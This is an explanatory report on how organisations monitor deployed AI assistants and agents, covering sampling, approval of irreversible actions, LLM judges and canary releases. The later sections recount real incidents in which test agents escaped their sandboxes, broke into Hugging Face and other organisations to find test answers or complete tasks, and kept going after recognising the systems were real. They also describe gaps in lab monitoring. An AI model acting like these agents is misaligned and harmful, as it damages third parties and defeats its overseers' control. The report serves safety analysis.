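The retailer could also choose its 65 checks more carefully. If only 1,000 of the assistant's daily answers concern refunds, and those are the ones that cost money, using all 65 checks on them raises their sampling rate from 0.65% to 6.5%. Microsoft (2026) applies a similar idea in a tool that picks out the most informative records of live use. The company calls checking every record wasteful and checking none risky. But a filter finds only the sort of problem its designers expected, so it makes sense to keep some checks random.

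### Actions that nobody can undo

Sampling works because catching one error prevents later ones. If an agent deletes a company's only copy of a database, the first error does all the damage, and reviewing every action in the log an hour later would not recover the data.

The check therefore has to come before the action, and checking only a sample is not enough. If staff examine 6.5% of proposed actions and recognise 80% of the bad ones they examine, they will stop a single disastrous deletion only about 5% of the time. Somebody has to approve every action of this kind, or the company has to withdraw the AI's permission to take such actions.

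Approval is worth its cost when

*q* × *d* × *H* > *c*

where *q* is the chance that a proposed action is wrong, *d* is the chance that the approver notices, *H* is the harm if nobody does, and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose an agent proposes 50 deletions a day, and one in 10,000 would destroy data worth $1 million. The average harm is $100 per deletion. An engineer who spends ten minutes on each, at a cost of $5, and recognises 80% of the bad ones prevents $80 of harm each time.

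The engineer would spend over eight hours a day on approvals and see a dangerous request about once every 200 days. If boredom led the engineer to recognize only 5% of dangerous requests, each check would prevent $5 of harm, which is what it costs. The company should therefore keep approvals rare. It could let the agent delete temporary files in a separate folder without asking, and save the engineer's attention for live data.

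Alternatively, the agent can recommend an action and a person can carry it out, as engineers do for one agent that Pan and colleagues studied. Typing a command may take more thought than clicking "approve", but it doesn't guarantee that the person will catch a mistake. Amazon's engineer acted on a tool's advice himself and still trusted the outdated wiki it drew on.

A company can sometimes keep an action reversible long enough for sampling to work again. If the retailer holds each supplier payment for 24 hours, staff who discover a fault within an hour and stop the agent four hours later can cancel nearly all the wrong payments. However, suppliers wait a day for their money, and an isolated wrong payment will still usually go out before anyone sees it. Many systems can tolerate some delay. In 15 of Pan and colleagues' 20 case studies, the agent did not have to respond in real time, and some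 processed their requests in hourly or overnight batches.

### Sending doubtful outputs to experts

Human review takes less work if people concentrate on the outputs most likely to be wrong. Pan and colleagues describe two teams that do this, one with an agent for insurance claims and the other with an assistant for cloud engineers. An LLM judge gives each response a confidence score. The system sends responses that score below a set threshold to human experts and accepts the rest automatically. The experts also check a random share of the accepted responses, for example 5%, and the developers use the experts' findings to revise the agent's instructions.

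In the retailer's case, suppose 200 of the 10,000 daily answers are wrong. The judge sends 1,000 doubtful answers to staff, including 140 of the wrong ones, and staff recognise 112 of those as wrong. Staff also read a random 450 of the other 9,000 answers. The reviews cost $725 and the judge another $100. If staff read all 10,000 answers, they would catch 160 wrong ones at a cost of $5,000, so the retailer catches about 70% as many errors for about a sixth of the cost.

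The 450 random checks test whether the judge's confidence is justified. That is the reason to spend $225 on them, even though they catch only about two errors a day. Suppose the retailer shortens its returns limit but forgets to update the page that both the judge and the assistant use. The judge would mark every resulting wrong answer as correct with high confidence and send none of them to staff. If staff randomly check 5% of answers and recognize 80% of the errors they see, they would discover the problem after an average of 25 wrong answers. Without random checks, they would discover it only when someone complained.

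The threshold for sending a case to a person should depend on the stakes, because a judge's confidence doesn't measure potential harm. A judge might be unsure about a clumsy greeting and quite sure about a $10,000 refund that the customer should not get. A large refund should go to a person even when the judge has little doubt about it.

The retailer also needs a plan for a sudden rise in the number of answers the judge rates with low confidence. If a software update raises that number from 1,000 to 5,000 a day, staff will need 83 hours to read each day's answers and will probably start to rush. Such a rapid rise is also a good reason to suspect a fault, and the retailer could respond by returning to the previous version.

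### Limited releases

A canary deployment gives a new version to a small share of users first, which reduces the harm a fault does before anyone notices it. In a worked example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a new version fails on 20% of the requests it handles. Releasing it to everyone would make 20% of all requests fail, but a canary that receives 5% of requests keeps the overall failure rate to 1%.

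A 1% failure rate is also easy to mistake for normal variation, so engineers who look only at the overall rate could miss the fault and release the new version to everyone. Google therefore compares the canary with the control. In the example, 20% of requests to the new version fail, compared with hardly any to the old one, so the engineers can see the fault and roll the change back.

*Canary analysis* (2018) explains that Google's automated canary service checks whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, not whether the system is healthy overall. If the old and new versions of the retailer's assistant both give the wrong returns limit, the comparison will show no difference. Google also advises engineers to use absolute targets, which for the assistant could include the correct returns limit.

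Timing can distort the comparison. Google considers it risky to compare the whole service before and after a change, because people may use it differently at the weekend and on a Monday. It also advises engineers not to judge a 30-minute canary by errors per hour, because that hour may include errors from before the canary began. Customer complaints about returns can arrive weeks after the answer, so a two-day trial can miss them.

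#### Adapting canaries to AI

Google's example uses failed requests, which software can count automatically, but a person has to assess what the assistant wrote. A 5% canary would handle 500 of the retailer's 10,000 daily answers, and staff sampling at their usual 0.65% would read about three of them, so they would need to sample the canary at a higher rate.

During the trial, the retailer could instead check all 500 canary answers and 500 from the control, for $500 a day. If the new version gets 7% wrong and the old one 2%, reviewers who catch 80% of errors would find about 28 wrong answers in the canary and eight in the control. One day of checks would probably be enough to justify stopping the release. Anthropic's trial releases to small groups missed its 2025 bugs, so limiting the audience helps little unless the checks can detect the fault.

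Google recommends checking a very small canary for the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes, then using a larger one to look for subtler problems. The retailer could check the small canary for answers that promise money or reveal personal data, then measure small changes in accuracy in the larger one.

Engineers can test some new versions without exposing customers to them by copying live requests to the new version and discarding its responses, which Google calls traffic teeing. This is safe for an assistant that only writes text, provided the copies stay private. But an agent that issues refunds might pay each customer twice. Google warns that artificial test requests could similarly cause a billing system to charge real customers.

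#### Harm that escapes the canary

A canary limits how many people use the new version, but that version may still affect everyone else. Google notes that the canary and the control may share data stores and other infrastructure. If an agent in the canary sets the wrong returns limit in a shared database, customers on the old version will see it too. Comparing the two groups may not reveal the error, because both get the same wrong answer.

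Google also says that its simple model of canary risk covers only availability, not incidents such as data leaks. An agent with access to every customer's records could leak them all even if the canary limits it to serving 5% of users. A canary therefore can't replace narrow permissions or approval of irreversible actions.

Canaries also can't catch faults that appear without a release, such as a policy page that goes out of date. They should still often be useful, because Google says changes to its programs or settings trigger most of its incidents.

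Canary releases can also protect customers from mistakes made by internal coding tools. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, report that CloudKitchens uses canaries for over 80% of its service releases. They recommend canaries to guard against errors as AI writes more code, although they say careful human inspection has so far kept their code's quality from declining.

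### Matching the checks to the blast radius

The table gives rough starting points, based on the retailer's figures. A company with different volumes or harms should work out its own rates.

| The worst that one fault could do | Example | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Waste employees' time | A tool that summarises meetings for staff | Logs, and a few random checks a week |
| Cost many people small sums | An assistant that answers customers | A sample of about 1%, automatic checks on prices and deadlines, and a canary for each new version |
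| Cause large losses that staff can reverse | An agent that approves payments | A sample of 5–10%, a one-day hold on payments, and authority for on-call staff to stop the agent |
| Destroy data or expose secrets | An agent with administrator access | No permission for such actions where possible, and otherwise human approval each time |

A tool moves down the table if its outputs start reaching a wider audience. If staff begin sending the meeting summaries to clients, for example, a commitment the tool invented could cost the company money, and a few checks a week would no longer be enough.

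Sampling does little against a single piece of bad advice. If Meta had sampled 6.5% of its forum agent's posts, it would probably have missed the one that led to the data exposure. Requiring a second person to approve any change that widened access to sensitive data would have been more effective, and very few actions would need that check.

### How much organisations check in practice

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* surveyed 1,340 people between 18 November and 2 December 2025. It suggests that many organisations record what their agents do but don't routinely evaluate live outputs.

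| Practice | All respondents | Respondents with agents in production |
|---|---|---|
| Some way to observe the agent's activity | 89% | 94% |
| Detailed records of individual steps | 62% | 71.5% |
| Evaluation of live outputs | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| No evaluation at all | 29.5% | 22.8% |

On these figures, more than half of those with agents in production do not evaluate live outputs. Some may read conversations informally. Others presumably look at their logs only after somebody complains, which is the lightest of the retailer's four options.

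LangChain sells tools for monitoring agents, so it benefits if companies think they are behind on monitoring. Its survey respondents are also unusual, since 63% work in technology and 49% at organisations with fewer than 100 people. An earlier edition, *State of AI Agents*, put evaluation of live outputs at 32.5%. That hints at slow growth, though the two surveys' respondents may have differed.

Teams use human review and LLM judges for this work at similar rates. In LangChain's survey, 59.8% reported using human review and 53.3% reported using LLM judges. Of the 31 systems for which Pan and colleagues had data, 52% used an LLM judge, and most of those also used human checks.

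Neither survey reports what fraction of outputs organisations check. Most available figures come from software vendors' instructions, which show what vendors recommend or allow, but customers may do something different.

| Vendor | Stated sampling rate |
|---|---|
| Databricks | 100% for safety and security checks; 5–20% for expensive LLM judges; 30–50% during development |
| AWS | 10% as an example; customers can choose from 0.01% to 100% |
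| Fiddler | 5–20%, which it says is often as good as full coverage for following trends |

The Databricks figures come from *Set up production monitoring*. AWS gives its example in *Evaluation types* and the permitted range in *SamplingConfig*. According to Fiddler's *Configure evaluator downsampling*, a 10% sampling rate cuts calls to an LLM judge by about 90%, while the system still stores every record. Staff can therefore go back to the unchecked outputs if they later discover a fault.

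These rates are much higher than the 0.65% that the formula gives for the retailer's assistant, mainly because software checks are cheaper than human ones. If an LLM judge costs one cent per answer and the other figures stay the same, a rate of 5% is cheapest when each wrong output does $6 of harm, and 20% when it does $96. This range seems reasonable for a customer assistant. For the payments agent, where a wrong output costs $500, the cheapest rate would be about 46%.

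Fiddler's claim applies only to trends. A 10% sample can show that an assistant's accuracy has fallen from 95% to 90% over a month, but it will miss a single dangerous answer at least nine times out of ten. This may be why Databricks recommends checking every output for safety and security.

No official standard sets how much monitoring each level of blast radius needs. Rao and colleagues found a lack of trusted guidelines for monitoring AI systems, and they listed as open questions how often to monitor and whether monitoring should depend on risk. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Meanwhile, a company can replace the guesses in the formula with its own records. Past incidents show how often faults appear and how long staff take to stop them, and refunds and repair bills give a minimum estimate of the harm.

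## Internal models at AI laboratories

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed released agents to their own staff first because they expected errors there to do less harm. AI laboratories also run their newest models internally first, but the internal version can be more dangerous than the one they sell.

### Why the order can reverse

Staff at an AI laboratory often work with a model that the public has never used, whereas a shop that tries out an assistant on its employees usually gives customers much the same one later. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, says that models in development may not have finished their safety training. Laboratories also deliberately switch off some safeguards. To measure how well a model can hack, for example, they have to run it without the filters that stop customers from using it to hack.

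Internal agents may also be able to damage more. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI's coding agents can use some company systems, read the code behind the company's safeguards and, in some cases, try to change those safeguards.

The main advantage of an internal audience is that a knowledgeable employee reads the output, but this advantage may also be missing. Laboratories run evaluations, which test what a model can or will do, many thousands of times. Nobody reads most of these runs while the agent is working.

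Whether the internal or public model is more dangerous depends on the kind of error. A false answer or a fault like GPT-4o's excessive flattery will usually do more harm in public, because a public chatbot has far more readers than an experimental model. The internal version is more dangerous when the harm comes from what an agent can access.

### An audit of 22 incidents

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audits 22 incidents in which agents went beyond their approved limits. Most happened during testing.

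| Setting | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Evaluations | 12 |
| Internal tests | 6 |
| Training or evaluation environments that reached public services | 3 |
| Deployment | 1 |

The audit covers public incidents from January 2025 to 26 September 2026 in which a language-model agent used tools to do, or try to do, something its operator had not approved. Each incident also needed a primary source, such as a report from the developer, the evaluator or a government body. Press coverage alone was not enough.

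The table does not show that agents are safer in deployment than in tests, because nobody knows how many runs took place in each setting and failure rates therefore cannot be calculated. The need for a primary source also makes the table more likely to include failures at laboratories that publish reports on them. A small company whose agent deletes a database has little reason to write such a report. The PocketOS deletion is not among the 22. The Agent Incident Registry, which has looser rules and covers a longer period, lists 92 failures without an attacker.

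The rule also leaves out chatbots that only give wrong answers, so Air Canada's would not qualify. The counts depend on what the audit treats as one incident. It counts three intrusions by Anthropic's models separately, but counts an attack by about 700 OpenAI agents as one incident. Bouke therefore describes the numbers as counts within this collection, not estimates for all agents.

The audit shows that a test environment can have a large blast radius. In 19 of the 22 incidents, an environment that was supposed to be isolated had an open route to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a reason to expect trouble in cybersecurity tests in particular, since they reward persistence and finding ways around obstacles.

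### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including an experimental one it did not intend to release. Agents running on these models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to the test. About 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board, according to Bouke, and about 700 of them took part in the intrusion.

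OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained production credentials and limited internal data. In the process, they used an account belonging to a customer of another service and an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal.

OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data or its products. A severity rubric that starts with customer impact would rank the breach near the bottom, even though another company had lost control of part of its live systems.

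#### The warnings before the breach

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation can continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents overload an internal service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
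| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it tells Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws attention to the decision of 27 June. The right choice was less clear then than it is now, because a hacking test should produce suspicious activity. But staff can restart an evaluation, and a delay of a few days does little harm compared with a break-in at another company. Under the rule for stopping an agent, even a small chance of a real escape would have justified a pause.

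The information from May also did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that they were unaware of the message board and its significance. Responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in to the service, blocked the routes they knew of and let the tests resume.

OpenAI acknowledged in its first disclosure that Hugging Face's own security team had detected and stopped the activity on Hugging Face's systems. If the agents had attacked a company with weaker security, the intrusion might have continued until OpenAI's alert on 19 July.

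Finding every copy of the model also took time. OpenAI stopped the active evaluations soon after the alert, and by 23 July staff had reported that everything using that family of models was shut down. They then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

#### Would the public safeguards have worked?

OpenAI admits that it had not applied its public models' safeguards to all internal evaluations. It later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, and found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. This is good evidence that the behavior depended on the test setup as well as the model.

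OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system, which reads an agent's chain of thought, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This claim is less convincing because the company improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident, an advantage the monitor would not have had in July. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and staff let the evaluation continue after the alert on 27 June.

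OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated how the agents behaved. Redwood Research says this work did not include checking the claims in OpenAI's report, and it believes that redactions removed important information from the published version of its findings.

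### Anthropic's three intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, affecting three organisations in total.

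In the most serious intrusion, which involved four runs against one organisation, Claude took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In a third incident, a model broke into a company's web application.

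A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that runs evaluations for it, had left the test machines connected to the internet. Claude had been told in its instructions that there was no connection. The models had safety training but were running without the filters that Anthropic puts on its public versions. Anthropic says those filters would have blocked what the models did.

Anthropic acted quickly once it began its review on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, identified the three incidents the next day, and notified the organisations on 27 July. OpenAI, by comparison, took at least 29 days to warn the agency behind the Medicare portal. But Anthropic's earliest incident, in April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either.

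The checks in place were unlikely to find such rare events. Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but generally had software review only a sample of the records afterwards. It does not give the sample's size, but a random 5% of these runs would have had only about a 26% chance of including any of the six.

#### A mistake in the setup or in the model?

Anthropic's explanation changed over the following month. On 30 July, the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the setup was more at fault than the model's behaviour. By 31 August, it blamed both, saying that the models had been willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task and may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet.

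The second explanation seems better. Someone had left the connection open, but in all four runs of the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real and continued anyway. As with Amazon's Kiro, the agent's error still counts despite the setup error.

There is some evidence that newer models behave better, which would weaken the case for treating the newest internal model as the most dangerous. The most recent of the three models stopped on its own when it realised that it had broken into a real system, though Anthropic warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. In Anthropic's later simulation of one incident, two newer models took harmful actions much less often than the original model, but still at rates Anthropic called concerning. The newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated,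 so they might have acted differently on a real network.

Other developers had similar problems that summer. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes a Meta model that breached an outside company during a test, and a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that left its test environment to look up answers.

### What the laboratories paused and changed

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted their own work. OpenAI describes its first measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and Anthropic describes its own in a post of 31 August. Some of the measures concern reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

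| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | Use of its most advanced models in research clusters if they could run code or use tools with internet access; two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | External cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and internal ones briefly; higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks |
| Restored | A limited way to run code fairly soon, then other work case by case | Both kinds of evaluation, and most reinforcement learning |
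| Still paused when it reported | Its largest planned training run, and many uses of its next model, Astra | Some high-risk training environments |
| Changed | Monitoring of all training and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Software that blocks suspected escapes, and monitoring of most other internal use of agents |

OpenAI's most useful change may be that responders must now justify continuing an activity after one of the most severe alerts. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false positive. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

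The rule is still slow compared with how fast an agent can act. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects a problem, so nearly an hour could pass before anyone pauses the activity. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases. Anthropic's new software blocks a suspected escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This approach protects better against irreversible actions, though it will also end some harmless tasks.

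Neither approach works if people ignore what the software finds. Anthropic admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

Anthropic also now asks outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards to turn internet access off by default, check that it is off before each evaluation, and confirm that every task has a solution. Agents are more likely to exceed their limits when they can't solve a task the intended way. OpenAI's experience supports this. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test behind the Hugging Face breach, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

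#### A second pause at OpenAI

Despite the summer's changes, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that training and internal use of these models resumed on 1 October.

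OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without any internet access and plans to do so until it considers its safeguards adequate, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. It had previously kept a few connections for services such as logging and authentication. OpenAI then had its own agents attack the training environment, and they gained some internet access through weaknesses in almost all of those services.

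Blocking web access during training is the same remedy as taking delete permission away from a coding agent. It probably makes training less realistic, since customers will expect the finished model to use the web, but the company no longer has to judge quickly whether each connection is harmless.

How well the repairs work is uncertain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had found further weaknesses. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

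### How much checking does internal use need?

These incidents are unusual. In March 2026, OpenAI said that it had monitored more than 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic over five months. It reported about 1,000 moderate alerts across tens of millions of sessions, and none at the highest level.

That is fewer than one alert in 10,000 sessions, or about seven a day, few enough for a small team to investigate. Many of the alerts came from staff who were deliberately testing the system, so the rate in ordinary work was even lower. Tarre adds that the monitor caught every problem that employees had reported separately, although employees can only report what they notice. OpenAI could not confidently estimate how many cases the monitor missed. The monitor was also designed to detect agents that defied their users or broke security rules, so an ordinary bug in an agent's code would not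 have triggered an alert.

The figures covered coding agents, and the monitors did not run on the evaluations behind the Hugging Face breach. A company can therefore monitor nearly all of one kind of internal use and still miss the most dangerous kind. Anthropic was also monitoring its internal coding agents before July, but says this monitoring missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

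OpenAI's new rules depend on how capable a model is and whether it has tools, not on who reads its output. The strictest monitoring applies to Astra, which the company thinks may have critical hacking abilities. Since 7 August, OpenAI has required monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, including in everyday internal work.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. If 30% of a laboratory's model use involved tools, monitoring only that part would add about 6% to the total computing power used, compared with 20% for monitoring everything. That difference is a good reason to use lighter checks for simple text requests.

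Checking every run of a high-risk test can be worthwhile even though almost all runs are harmless. Suppose each of Anthropic's three intrusions cost $1 million to put right. Only one run in 23,500 was involved, but the average cost would be about $21 a run. Automated monitoring at $1 a run would pay for itself by preventing one of the three intrusions.

An unreleased model that an employee uses to summarise meeting notes, without tools, needs only the light checks that suit any office assistant. If the same model has administrator access to a research cluster, software should check its actions before they take effect, even if only one engineer sees its output.
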